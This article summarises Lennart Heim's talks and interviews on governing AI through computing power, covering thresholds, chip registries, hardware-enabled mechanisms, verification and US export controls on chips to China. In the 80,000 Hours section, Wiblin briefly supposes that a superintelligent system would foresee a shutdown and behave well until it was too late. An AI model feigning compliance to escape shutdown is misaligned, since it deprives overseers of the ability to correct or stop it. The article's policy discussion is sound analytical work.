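# Lennart Heim's Talks and Podcast Interviews on Governing AI Computing Power

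## The introductory talks: why computing power can be governed

Lennart Heim is a computer engineer and policy researcher who works on compute governance, the use of computing hardware to oversee artificial intelligence. "Compute" means computing power and the hardware that supplies it. Heim has argued since 2021 that governments can gain more control over how companies build AI by regulating the specialised chips in data centres than by regulating software, data or finished products, because officials can count the chips, withhold them and trace them to a handful of manufacturers.

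Heim trained as a computer engineer and studied at RWTH Aachen and ETH Zürich. In October 2021 he published *Transformative AI and Compute*, a four-part series of posts that he described as a test of his interest in the subject and fit for it. He co-founded Epoch, a group that measures trends in machine learning, and became a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a post he held during the 2023 appearances. According to RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, he worked at the American policy research institute from January 2024 to December 2025. He led the compute team at its Center on AI, Security, and Technology. He now works independently in Washington on semiconductors and AI policy, and remains an adjunct fellow at GovAI.

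His main appearances reached rather different audiences:

- 22 February 2023: a conversation on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast for people who follow China and technology, which Welch and Schneider (2023) published as *AI Compute 101*.
- 30 March and 6 April 2023: two podcast episodes for a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, the Future of Life Institute's *Lennart Heim on the AI Triad* (2023) and the Future of Life Institute's *Lennart Heim on Compute Governance* (2023).
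- 22 June 2023: a three-hour interview for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with social impact, published by Wiblin and Harris (2023) as *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*.
- 26 June 2023: an introductory talk planned for an effective altruism meetup in Berlin.
- 2023 to 2025: a run of interviews on American export controls.
- 31 May 2025: an address to specialists in technical AI policy in Washington, Heim's *Day 2 Opening Remarks* (2025).
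- August 2025: a ChinaTalk debate on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China.

The plan for the Berlin talk follows the usual order of the introduction. Heim was to begin with recent events in AI, then discuss the properties that make compute governable, the supply chain behind it, and functions that manufacturers could build into chips, and finish with GovAI's policy work and a summary. The first forty minutes of the 80,000 Hours interview cover much of the same material at greater length.

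### Compute and the AI triad

Heim told Wiblin and Harris that the field had not settled on a definition of compute. His own definition covers the physical products that people need to develop and run AI systems. The basic unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single piece of arithmetic such as adding or dividing two numbers. Training runs are measured in total FLOP, and chips in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A chip processes 8-bit numbers faster than 64-bit ones, and AI developers have been moving to the smaller formats. Heim prefers "AI chip" or "AI accelerator" to "GPU" (graphics processing unit), since Google's own processors do the same job under another name.

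AI systems need compute for training, when they learn from examples, and for inference, when people use the finished system. On ChinaTalk, Heim illustrated the difference with a phone's voice assistant. Developers train it in a data centre on millions of hours of speech, and it can then run on the phone. ChatGPT, which by his estimate then had around a million users a day, needed data centres for inference too.

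Compute, data and algorithms are the three inputs to an AI model. People in the field call them the AI triad, a term that Jordan Schneider, the ChinaTalk host, credited the American official Ben Buchanan with popularising. Heim also likes the phrase "AI production function", borrowed from economics. The inputs produce a trained model, so whoever governs them has some control over what comes out. When Wiblin asked whether talent should be a fourth input, Heim answered that talented people matter because they improve the other three. He told Welch and Schneider that whether compute matters most was still open to debate, and that somebody should be working on it "even if it's just one-third of the production function".

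### Why chips differ from data and algorithms

Heim separates two claims behind the case for concentrating on compute. The first is that compute can be governed, and the second is that governing it gives some control over AI.

For the claim that compute is governable, Heim starts from what he calls excludability, meaning that it is possible to keep someone from using the thing. An algorithm in this context is a technique, such as the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. It ends up as computer code, and anyone with access to the code can copy it in two keystrokes. Data is more cumbersome because there are terabytes of it, but it sits on hard drives all the same, and Wiblin added that nobody needs to steal a rival's copy of Wikipedia when they can download their own. A chip is a physical object. Someone has to make it, ship it and install it, and at each of those points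 someone else can refuse. It also has a finite speed, so while one user's program takes up all of its capacity, nobody else can use it. (Economists would call this last property rivalry and treat it separately; Heim folds it into excludability.)

He then turns to quantifiability. Nobody has a good measure of how much better one algorithm is than another, and since algorithms are ideas, a large advance such as the transformer is hard to predict. Data has a size, but size is a poor measure of its worth. Heim points out that developers may train on Wikipedia twice because the text is good, would probably not do the same with Reddit, and try to leave out the message board 4chan altogether. There is no agreed scale for ranking these three sources.

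Chips, by contrast, set a ceiling that anyone can work out:

maximum training compute = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × seconds of use

Suppose a developer has 1,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP/s, and runs them for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The developer can then perform at most 7.8 × 10^24 operations. If the developer reported a training run ten times as large on that hardware in that time, the report would be false. Heim mentioned this kind of check to Wiblin. The real total will be lower, because chips spend part of their time idle or waiting for data from one another. Heim granted that a figure in FLOP/s simplifies matters, but he claimed that compute is still easier to measure than data or algorithms.

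When Wiblin brought up the concentration of the chip industry, Heim distinguished it from excludability and quantifiability, which he called "fundamental features" of compute. Those two features exist because compute is made of physical objects, and they would hold however many firms made chips. Heim called the industry's concentration a "state of affairs", a convenient outcome of industrial history that could in theory change. He did not expect it to change soon, since he regards advanced chips as the most complex product people have ever made. The distinction affects how much a policy can rely on each property. If a second ASML or TSMC appeared, governments could still count chips and withhold them, but they would need the cooperation of more firms and probably more countries.

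### From ASML to the cloud

The chain begins in the Netherlands with ASML, the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the smallest transistors. ASML sells them to a few chip factories, or "fabs". The most important belong to TSMC in Taiwan, which Heim said has about 90% of the market for cutting-edge chips; he also named Samsung and Intel. The fabs make chips that other companies design. The best-known designer of AI chips is Nvidia, which manufactures none itself. TSMC or a third firm turns the finished wafers into separate chips, a step called packaging, and returns them to Nvidia to sell. Heim told Wiblin and Harris that the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan account for most of the cutting-edge supply chain.

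Newcomers find it hard to enter this market. Heim says Japanese firms wasted billions trying to develop extreme-ultraviolet technology before ASML succeeded. Even a stolen ASML machine would be of limited use, because the company sends a team of engineers to stay with each one and keep it running, and only a handful of people have the skill to do this.

Heim adds the cloud as another link in the chain. Most AI chips end up in large data centres whose owners rent them out, and most AI laboratories belong to or partner with a cloud provider. A cloud provider can cut off a customer at any moment, which gives regulators an advantage they lack at the earlier links, since sellers will struggle to control what happens to a chip once it has left the country.

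This concentration exists only at the cutting edge, so the argument holds only if cutting-edge chips matter. Wiblin asked why a data centre, which can sprawl, couldn't use a much larger number of cruder chips, since a phone needs tiny transistors only because it is small. Heim answered that smaller transistors use less energy per operation, and energy and cooling are a large part of the cost. He added that the chips in a training run must exchange data very fast, which they can do only over short cables, so a sprawling machine loses speed. Using older chips is therefore possible but expensive, and increasingly so as the number of chips grows.

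### From compute to capability

Governing compute gives some control over AI only if compute affects what models can do. Heim offered two pieces of evidence that it does. He and his colleagues had gathered figures on the training of leading machine-learning systems and found that the compute used had doubled about every six months over the previous ten years. Researchers have also observed scaling laws, meaning that a model's performance improves at a predictable rate as developers train it with more compute and data. The growth figure on its own shows only that developers thought more compute was worth paying for, so the argument needs the scaling laws to connect that spending to results.

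Doubling every six months means a fourfold increase each year and roughly a millionfold increase in ten years. Moore's law, the long-standing trend of the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years, yields a 32-fold increase over the same period. Better transistors therefore account for a small part of the growth. Heim attributed much of the rest to developers spending more money on chips and building larger clusters, and he doubted that this could go on forever. He noted on ChinaTalk that an earlier analysis had found a doubling time of about three months, so growth had already slowed. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War* and co-hosted that day, remarked that large technology firms could easily afford to spend $1 billion, and Heim agreed that a training run of that size might be coming. He had estimated the cost of training PaLM, a Google language model, at only $9 million to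 $14 million. Two years later, in his May 2025 address, Heim still described the growth of AI's demand for compute and energy as exponential.

As a result, few actors can train frontier models. Heim estimated in June 2023 that fewer than ten data centres in the world had enough chips to train a system like GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A regulator who could oversee those data centres would oversee the most capable models.

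Heim himself raised the main complication, which is that a model's capabilities depend on its algorithms as well as its compute. He told Welch and Schneider about research by a colleague at Epoch, which found that better algorithms had contributed about as much to progress in image recognition as additional compute had. Because algorithms keep improving, a limit on compute would slow the growth of capabilities without stopping it, and in time a given capability would need less compute than the limit allowed. Heim accepted that governing compute would fail if a new technique let everybody train GPT-4 on a smartphone. How fast training costs fall became the central dispute of the 80,000 Hours interview.

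### Knowledge, distribution and enforcement

*Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, in which Heim, Anderljung and colleagues summarise a 2024 report by nineteen researchers, names three ways governments could use this control. They could learn who is developing powerful systems, distribute compute to projects they consider beneficial, and use it to help enforce rules against reckless or malicious developers. *What is compute governance?*, an introductory web page, credits Heim with much the same scheme, calling the three uses monitoring, promoting and restricting. Its example of monitoring is that regulators might use the compute behind a model as an index and attach rules to models above a certain amount. Restrictions could serve as "emergency brakes". The second Future of Life Institute episode discusses monitoring, restricting and subsidising compute in turn. Governments were already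 piloting some of these ideas when the 2024 report came out, but others still needed basic research.

Subsidised compute for academics is the clearest case of distribution. Heim discussed it on ChinaTalk in relation to the National AI Research Resource, then a proposed American programme to give university researchers, start-ups and small businesses access to computing power. He argued for it on the grounds that academics cannot take part in frontier research without large amounts of compute, and that they might use it for work that companies have less reason to do, such as finding out how AI systems function.

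Schneider thought the simple practical solution was to give researchers credits to spend with a commercial cloud provider. Heim agreed that many people distrusted a federally run alternative, but he did not think credits would be enough. Running thousands of chips together is its own academic discipline, and a team without that skill might spend $10 million on a job that should cost $1 million. Researchers would need engineers as well as money.

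Heim worried more about what would happen if the scheme worked. Academics with enough compute would build powerful systems, and many would follow custom and publish them for anyone to download. Heim, by his own account a lifelong supporter of open-source software, had come to argue against this for the most capable future models because of the harm people could do with them. He and his GovAI colleague Markus Anderljung had recommended that the planners of the research resource use "structured access", in which outside researchers send queries to a model through an interface and never hold a copy of it. The recommendation reflects how closely he ties distribution to restriction, since the public body that hands out compute can attach conditions to it.

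The comparison with nuclear energy extends the same idea to the international level. A nuclear fuel bank already exists, a shared reserve of reactor fuel meant to save countries from having to enrich uranium themselves. As "the most extreme example", Heim suggested to Wiblin and Harris a compute bank, a set of data centres that a new international agency would manage, with access for those who develop frontier systems responsibly. Uranium and AI chips are alike in that both are physical and come from few suppliers. The parallel is weaker for the end products, because inspectors can weigh and account for reactor fuel, while a trained model is a file that people can copy as easily as any algorithm. The agency could decide who trains a model at the compute bank, but it would need further safeguards to control where the model went afterwards.

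### The objection that chips are everywhere

Unlike uranium, chips are also common in daily life. They are in phones, cars and light bulbs, and most of the work they do is unrelated to AI. Wiblin objected that governing AI through compute might mean governing all compute, which would affect and irritate many other industries. Heim called this a common and correct criticism of any attempt to govern compute as a whole, and described compute as "somewhat of a blunt tool".

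Heim replied that the target is much narrower, because AI developers use specialised chips. The general-purpose processor in a laptop can do almost anything, but more slowly. Graphics processors, which engineers first built for video games, perform the same simple calculation many times in parallel, as training a neural network requires. Manufacturers have since adapted them further for AI. Wiblin estimated a gain of 10 to 100 times from each of these two steps, and Heim, with some reservations about detail, agreed that the difference was large enough to matter. A developer using ordinary processors might need a hundred times as many. The AI chips that concern Heim draw around 500 watts and need active cooling, so no phone could hold one. He estimated that they make up less than 1% of all chips, and probably a smaller share than that.

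Wiblin asked whether this meant 1% of the chips or 1% of the computing power. Heim conceded that the share of computing power would be higher, since AI chips are much faster than other chips. His off-the-cuff figure was a share of chips. That is the relevant measure for Wiblin's objection because it bears on how many people and businesses a rule would affect, and the rule would not affect owners of phones and laptops.

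The tool is also blunt because owners of AI chips can use the same hardware to train a model for drug discovery or one that helps criminals, and a regulator cannot tell which from the number of chips alone. Heim described compute to Wiblin as a component of other policies: "It's not self-sufficient; you always need to add it to other stuff."

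## The 80,000 Hours interview: how rules on compute would work and how long they would last

An hour into the June 2023 interview, Wiblin asked Heim to assume that developers would soon train AI models that terrorists or a hostile state could use to do great harm. He then asked which rules on compute would keep such models away from them. Heim called this "a pretty big ask" but accepted it as a useful test. The rules he described start when a developer orders chips and end with an emergency shutdown.

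### From threshold to off switch

The scheme sets a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which extra rules apply. A developer planning a larger training run would first need a licence. This licence would have to go to the company because the model does not exist yet, and Heim compared it to a driver's licence. The trained model would then need its own licence before release. Testers would check it for dangerous abilities, and cloud providers would refuse to run a model that had not passed.

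Heim expected the licence for developers to be the harder one to win support for. A government that forbids a training run must believe that the model would be dangerous merely by existing, for instance because somebody could steal it. He thought most people would rather let developers train a model but stop them from releasing it, and the dangers are far easier to judge once the model can be tested.

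Regulators can translate a threshold into hardware. Heim's example was a limit that a developer would need roughly 5,000 chips and six months to reach, so the regulator would look out for anyone who wanted that many chips for that long. The ceiling on training compute is again chips × speed × time, and a realistic total also needs the utilisation, the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. Heim named neither a chip nor a utilisation. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put the speed of Nvidia's A100 at 312 trillion FLOP/s. With that chip and an assumed utilisation of 40%, the example gives:

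5,000 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (1.57 × 10^7) ≈ 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about 10^25 FLOP, or roughly what it took to train GPT-4.

To find these developers, Heim wanted a registry of everyone who had more than about 5,000 chips, along with some knowledge of who was using them. He said it was an open question whether anyone could stop people from gathering that much compute. He was encouraged by his guess that fewer than 100 actors in the world, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months. The registry could start as voluntary and later become mandatory for cloud providers. A regulator would then need to talk only to those providers, not to every AI laboratory.

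Cloud providers know how many chips a customer rented and for how many hours, because they bill for that, but they do not know what the chips were doing. Heim pointed out that Netflix can run on Amazon's data centres, even though Amazon owns a rival streaming service, because Amazon cannot see into its work. A customer with a large bill might have trained one big model or ten small ones, or used a finished model to answer requests. The bill does set an upper bound on the compute used, so a customer who never rented enough to cross the threshold cannot have trained a model above it on that provider's chips.

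Heim and colleagues later described another way for an operator to tell whether chips are training a model or serving a finished one, without opening anybody's files. Serving a model requires constant internet traffic to reach its users, while training mostly uses data stored nearby. Heim and colleagues also suggested limiting "know your customer" checks, the identity checks that banks already make, to direct buyers of large amounts of AI compute.

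Heim also wanted the same checks to help shut down harmful AI systems. If an AI system were running a disinformation campaign, the police should be able to contact the cloud provider directly, and the provider would know whose system it was and could turn it off. He compared this to shutting down an online drug market when lawyers' letters have failed. Wiblin noted that this would not work against a superintelligent system, which would foresee the shutdown and behave well until it was too late. Heim had in mind more ordinary cases, such as misuse or a released model that turns out to have abilities nobody had noticed. He admitted that he had not pushed the idea much.

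The proposal had already annoyed some owners of graphics processors, who were sharing pictures of flags with a chip and the words "come and take it". Heim replied that he did not care about one chip, or hundreds, or perhaps even thousands. Wiblin suggested calling the proposal "supercomputer regulation".

### The thresholds that became law

Governments have since adopted compute thresholds, though without Heim's licences. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure the system and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training above 10^26 operations, until President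 Trump revoked the order. California's Senate Bill 53 uses the same figure and counts fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) towards it, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

| Rule | Training compute | A100s needed for six months at 40% utilisation | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
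| Heim's example (2023) | about 10^25 | 5,000 | Proposal |
| EU AI Act | above 10^25 | about 5,000 | Enforceable |
| US Executive Order 14110 | above 10^26 | about 50,000 | Revoked |
| California Senate Bill 53 | above 10^26 | about 50,000 | In force |

The European rules come closest to Heim's licence for models. They became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). The Commission can now evaluate a model before release, restrict access to it, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Heim's licence was meant to make providers wait for approval, which the European rules still do not require.

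The American order also included a weaker version of the registry. It required cloud companies to report clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second, a figure given in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Five thousand A100s perform about 1.6 × 10^18 operations per second, so Heim's registry would have covered clusters about sixty times smaller.

All of these rules rely on developers' own reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check the reported figures or to detect a training run that a developer doesn't disclose.

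A more basic criticism is that training compute is a poor guide to danger. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between the two is unstable, and that thresholds ignore how people use a model after training. Heim and Koessler accepted that training compute is an imperfect proxy, but they thought Hooker had misjudged what thresholds are for. In their view, a threshold should be an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer study, and the results should decide which precautions a developer must take. Regulators can calculate training compute easily and estimate it before the run begins, when there is no model to test yet.

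Inference makes the filter less reliable, because since late 2024 developers have improved answers by letting models work longer on each question. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb that each extra order of magnitude of inference compute is worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with about 10^27. It would fall well below every threshold in the table but match models above all of them. Ord notes that many techniques stop helping before that point, though developers were quickly raising the limit. Counting inference towards the threshold would not be a simple fix, because the rule would then depend on how people use the model.

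Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually adds around 1% to the compute. The same paper puts the gain from improvements after training at the equivalent of 5 to 20 times more training compute, so a model can become much more capable with little change in its compute total. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that none of the European, American and British threshold regimes attaches any duty to inference. Ansari would keep thresholds as a first screen and add rules for models in use. That is close to Heim's position in 2023, when he told Wiblin that most AI compute already went to inference and that cloud providers should oversee it too. Overseeing inference is difficult because customer checks suit a few large clients with long training jobs, while requests to a finished model are far more numerous and often come from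 other programs.

The thresholds are also becoming outdated. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, but as of April it had not committed to doing so.

### Rules inside the chip

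Wiblin thought the next proposal, hardware-enabled mechanisms, sounded "a little bit magical". These are functions built into a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that controls it) that limit, record or prove how people use the chip. For example, a chip might be unable to train a large model without an unlock code, or might keep a log for inspectors. The idea appeals to Heim because so few companies make AI chips that persuading Nvidia or TSMC would cover most of the supply.

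Such mechanisms already exist in consumer products. An iPhone runs only Apple's operating system and the apps Apple approves, and its fingerprint and face sensors are paired with the individual phone, so a repair shop cannot simply swap in another. Apple took years to make this secure. Heim guessed that somebody could still buy a way into an iPhone for around $100 million, a price that would keep out ordinary hackers but not a government.

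Nvidia's attempt to limit cryptocurrency mining went less well. Miners were buying up graphics cards that gamers wanted, so Nvidia added firmware that detected Ethereum mining and slowed the card down. The limit worked for a time, but Nvidia then accidentally published firmware without it, hackers stole some of the company's source code in 2022, and users eventually got round the restriction.

Heim drew two lessons from this. First, AI training is harder to recognise than Ethereum mining, which always follows the same procedure, because training varies from one model to the next and developers could disguise it. Second, "everything eventually gets broken" given enough resources, and governments would commit a lot of them for AI. The damage depends on how the mechanism fails. If a rival can remove the limit from every chip with one software update, the country that sold it restricted chips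 has in effect sold it unrestricted ones. Much less is lost if somebody has to alter each chip by hand. Heim therefore wanted ways to confirm that a mechanism was still in place, including inspections. He also preferred to keep the chips in cloud data centres, where customers cannot touch them and the owner can reset them after each rental.

### Proof of what a developer trained

Heim was more excited about using the hardware to prove claims than to enforce bans. A developer can announce that it will train nothing above a certain size, but its rivals have to trust it. He pointed to Yonadav Shavit's paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposes a way to check such claims. The inspector knows how much compute the developer has, and so how many models of a given size it could have trained. The developer supplies a mathematical proof of each training run, and together the proofs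 must account for all of that compute.

But chips also do other work. A developer that used half its compute to serve customers or simulate the climate would have to show that it did not secretly train a model with that half. Heim called such proofs of non-training an open research question. They would be valuable because they would let parties that do not trust each other cooperate, and he compared them to a way for a country to prove how many nuclear missiles it has.

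Two years later, Heim told policy specialists in Washington that "trusting the math is sometimes better than trusting the people", which the organisers' summary shortened to "trust math over people". He added that whether an AI system is good is, unfortunately, not a technical property, so mathematics can settle only part of the matter. When it comes to what companies do, he said, "we just kind of trust them" for now. He asked the engineers in the room for more work on verification, first to check companies at home and eventually to support international agreements, as verification did in the Cold War.

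More proposals have appeared since then. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight of them and asked how far the compute needed for dangerous training could fall before each stopped working. They think inspectors could control chips in known facilities, at least by switching them off, and could track new chips from the few factories that make them. The methods are weakest at finding hidden chips. Satellites reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones, such as Heim's 5,000-chip cluster. Sales records and other documents help more. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, still have no known owner.

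### Wiblin's objection

Wiblin worried about smaller clusters. He told Heim that he did not think these measures were nearly enough, because people would be able to train really dangerous models on home computers in about ten years.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Heim used this figure to estimate when an individual could train such a model for $100,000. The price would have to fall by a factor of 1,000, or about ten halvings. Heim said that better algorithms halve the compute needed about once a year, and that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two to two and a half years. At the slower hardware rate, the cost halves 1.4 times a year, and ten halvings take 7.1 years. At the faster rate, which Heim used in his own calculation, they take 6.7 years. His spoken answer of "seven to eight years" was slightly cautious.

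Heim pointed out that $100,000 is still more than a home computer costs. At the same rates, five more halvings would take another three and a half years and bring the cost to about $3,000. The total time agrees with Wiblin's ten years.

Heim doubted that it would go so fast. The rate at which algorithms improved came from image recognition and might not hold for language models. New ideas might get harder to find, and laboratories had stopped publishing theirs. Memory was another obstacle because it was growing more slowly than speed. A large model took up half a terabyte to a terabyte, while a single chip held 40 to 80 gigabytes, so storing the model took about seven to thirteen of even the largest chips.

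Wiblin granted all this but replied that it hardly matters when costs fall exponentially. If the job turns out to be four times harder than expected, that adds only a year or two. Copying is also cheaper than inventing, since a newcomer can train a model on GPT-4's answers and skip much of the original work. The $100,000 budget also favoured Heim's argument, because an enormous number of organisations can spend $1 million or $10 million, and those with too few chips can run them for longer. People may worry more about GPT-5 or GPT-6 than about GPT-4, but a tenfold higher cost would also add only a few years. Wiblin concluded that governments might be able to deny people this compute for five or ten years. After that, governments must either control hardware much more heavily or accept that everybody has the models.

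### What the delay is for

Heim called stopping access forever a very high burden for any policy and did not claim that he could do it. His reply rests on two effects of efficiency, which he took from a paper about data and applied to compute. The access effect, which Wiblin described, is that a given ability gets cheaper, so more people obtain it. The performance effect is that the richest developers benefit from the same improvements and can do more with their large budgets, so by the time anybody can train a GPT-4, somebody else has a much better model.

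The lead could matter a great deal, which Heim illustrated with self-driving cars. A car that works 98% of the time stays off the road, and the first to reach 100% may win the whole market. If regulators can keep the leading developers responsible, those developers' models could defend everyone else against the weaker models that are widely available. Controls on compute would give people the years they need to prepare.

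Wiblin found this alarming because human police would be far too slow to take part in a fight between AI systems, so people would have to give the defending systems authority to act without them. The attacker may also need to find only one weakness in a computer network, while the defender has to fix them all. Heim accepted that some kinds of attack heavily favour the attacker, and he did not think the world was on track to prepare. He was still fairly optimistic, because most people don't want to do harm and the defenders would probably have the best systems.

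Training costs since 2023 have fit Wiblin's expectations better than Heim's doubts. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that a model at GPT-4's level gets about four times cheaper to train each year, while the interview's calculation used a factor of 2.6 to 2.8. At the faster rate, a thousandfold fall takes five years rather than seven. If that rate has held since the interview, the cost of training a model at GPT-4's level had fallen from $100 million to about $800,000 by December 2026. A hobbyist still couldn't afford that, but it is within the budgets Wiblin mentioned.

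The performance effect has also appeared. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how the price of compute fell while developers increased their use of it even faster, so the cost of training leading models rose dramatically. Heim interpreted the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in the same way. Many people heard that DeepSeek had needed only 2,000 graphics processors, while Altman spoke of having 100,000, and concluded that compute no longer mattered. In his 2025 address, Heim said that DeepSeek's result was fairly predictable and that this conclusion was wrong. Both men were right about the direction of events, but rising spending shows only that the leading developers have kept paying for an advantage. Heim's case for gaining time also requires that their models can protect people, which the spending does not show.

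According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), smaller models can imitate larger ones by using more inference compute on each task, so malicious users may turn to models that anyone can download. Ord draws nearly the opposite conclusion, because those users would have to pay for the extra compute themselves. If Ord is right, the owner of a home computer could have a copy of a dangerous model without being able to run it at full strength, and large holdings of chips would remain worth monitoring for longer than Wiblin feared.

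### The risk of surveillance

Wiblin worried that monitoring compute could enable authoritarianism and abuse of power, but he left the subject for a later episode because it needed a long discussion. Heim agreed that some of these mechanisms could help build a surveillance state. He had just floated the compute bank, the internationally managed set of data centres, and he stressed that he was not calling it a good idea. His main safeguard was to cover only AI compute and leave all other computers alone.

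Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that "some things are better ungoverned". They feared that private and commercial information would leak, and that officials or companies would abuse central control over such an important resource. They proposed leaving out small-scale computing, setting legal limits on what regulators may ask for, providing for review by courts, and revising the rules regularly.

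Falling costs threaten the first of these protections. A registry that starts at 5,000 chips affects a few dozen organisations and no private citizens. If the same ability later needs only 50 chips, the regulator has to leave that ability unregulated or extend the registry to small firms and universities. Wiblin could imagine the process ending in "laptop regulation", which people might find unacceptable or unworkable. Oversight of inference raises the problem sooner because, as Ansari notes, checking individual requests reveals far more about users than checking who has rented a cluster.

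## The interviews on export controls: what limits on chips were expected to do

Heim's example of compute governance already in force was a set of American export controls, rules that ban the sale of listed goods to certain countries or buyers, or require a license for it. In June 2023 he explained to Wiblin and Harris how the United States had restricted what China could buy on 7 October 2022. One part of the rules covers AI chips, and the other covers the equipment for making them and stops manufacturers such as TSMC from producing the chips for Chinese customers. Heim thought the two parts had to go together, because a ban on selling chips achieves little if China can build its own.

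The American government justified the limits in the text of the rules, saying that China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, had used the technology against the Uyghurs, and might use it for its armed forces. Heim explained that the banned chips sit in data centres, not in tanks and rockets as many people believe. Those weapons need processors closer to the one in a washing machine. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at President Biden's National Security Council, later described the theory behind the controls in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. Officials had expected the scaling laws to hold, so they thought computing power would soon matter much more than it did in 2022.

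Asked whether the controls were a good move, Heim said he was surer about restricting equipment than chips. He called cutting off the chips "more debatable" but supported it on balance, though he would have preferred treaties. His main reason was that it could make AI easier to govern, which had little to do with American power. People who opposed regulating or slowing AI kept answering "But China", and he hoped that a China less able to lead would weaken that argument and leave fewer developers to govern. He added that he was no expert on China and that people should be careful about believing they were in a race, since the belief changes which policies they choose.

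### The interconnect loophole

The 2022 rule applied to a chip only if it exceeded two limits, one on computing performance and one on interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which chips exchange data. The bandwidth limit was 600 gigabytes per second, which covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia kept the performance of its chips, cut the bandwidth to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold the new versions to China as the A800 and H800.

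Heim estimated that the slower connections made training a leading model 10%, or perhaps 30%, less efficient. If that loss takes the form of extra time, a 90-day training run would take at most 117 days. He said that anyone who thinks AI is important will accept that, and he wanted a limit that made the penalty tenfold or more.

The rule's second weakness was that it set no ceiling on performance for chips below the bandwidth limit, so Nvidia could have sold China faster chips every year. When Wiblin suggested that Chinese developers would fall further and further behind, Heim said this would not happen under the rule as written.

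Officials had included bandwidth because a limit on performance alone would also have caught gaming cards and, within about five years, perhaps a MacBook. Heim worried about a chip working with 10,000 others, not with 100. He wanted a feature that would stop chips from joining such a large group, but said that how to design one was an open question. As he remembered it, a separate rule on supercomputers was based on computing power per square metre, which a buyer could evade by spacing the machines further apart.

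In October 2023 the United States dropped the bandwidth test and limited processing performance instead. That closed the loophole but again risked restricting consumer chips, such as those in MacBooks. By January 2025 Heim was warning that one of Apple's most powerful desktop chips might eventually exceed the limit, so officials would have to keep deciding whether to change it.

### Why the effect should grow

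Heim did not think the controls prevented China from training a model like GPT-4 in 2023. He told Wiblin that they would become exponentially more effective, because developers keep using more compute and because chips keep improving. The doubling times he had given Welch and Schneider that February, six months for training compute and two years for Moore's law, make it possible to separate the two effects. If chip performance rises at the same rate as the transistor count, a developer who keeps up with the leading models needs this many times its original number of chips:

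| Years after the ban | With the original chips | With the newest chips | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 256 | 64 | 4 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 512 | 8 |

After four years, a developer who started with 1,000 chips would need 256,000 of the old model, while a rival with the newest chips would need 64,000. Growth in training compute raises both numbers by the same factor, so the ban accounts only for the fourfold difference between them, which comes from the improvement in chips. Heim spoke of eventually needing 16 times as many chips. Reaching that would take eight years at the pace of Moore's law, or four if chip performance doubled every year, as in the example he gave Wiblin.

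Growth in training compute still makes it harder to compensate for weaker chips by using more of them. Running four chips in place of one is easy when the total is small, but 256,000 chips need far more electricity and connections than 64,000.

The example assumes that China gets no better chips, but it did get some. Heim estimated in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (April 2025) that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C. He put Huawei's chips about four years behind, so his threefold gap is close to the fourfold one in the table. A rich country could pay for three times as many chips if it could get them. The effect of the controls therefore depends as much on how many chips China can obtain as on how good they are.

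### Smuggling, renting and a mistake at TSMC

Schneider doubted from the start that the United States could keep the number of smuggled chips down. In *Compute and the Future of US-China Relations* (Welch and Schneider, 2023), the second half of the February conversation, he compared chips to cocaine, which crosses every border. Chris Miller replied that cocaine ends up with a million consumers, while smuggled chips would end up in perhaps a hundred data centres, large buildings visible from space. Heim added that almost anybody can make cocaine, whereas all these chips come from a few factories.

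Heim was more concerned about renting chips. A developer in China can train a model on chips in Arizona without importing anything, and Schneider pointed out that the controls were written to allow most Chinese firms to do this. Miller noted that Alibaba's data centres abroad could legally buy the restricted chips. The October 2023 update addressed Miller's case by requiring a licence for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. It did not restrict renting from foreign companies. By January 2025, according to the chip analyst Dylan Patel, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was among the top customers of Oracle's and Google's clouds. A year later the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring such rentals under export controls.

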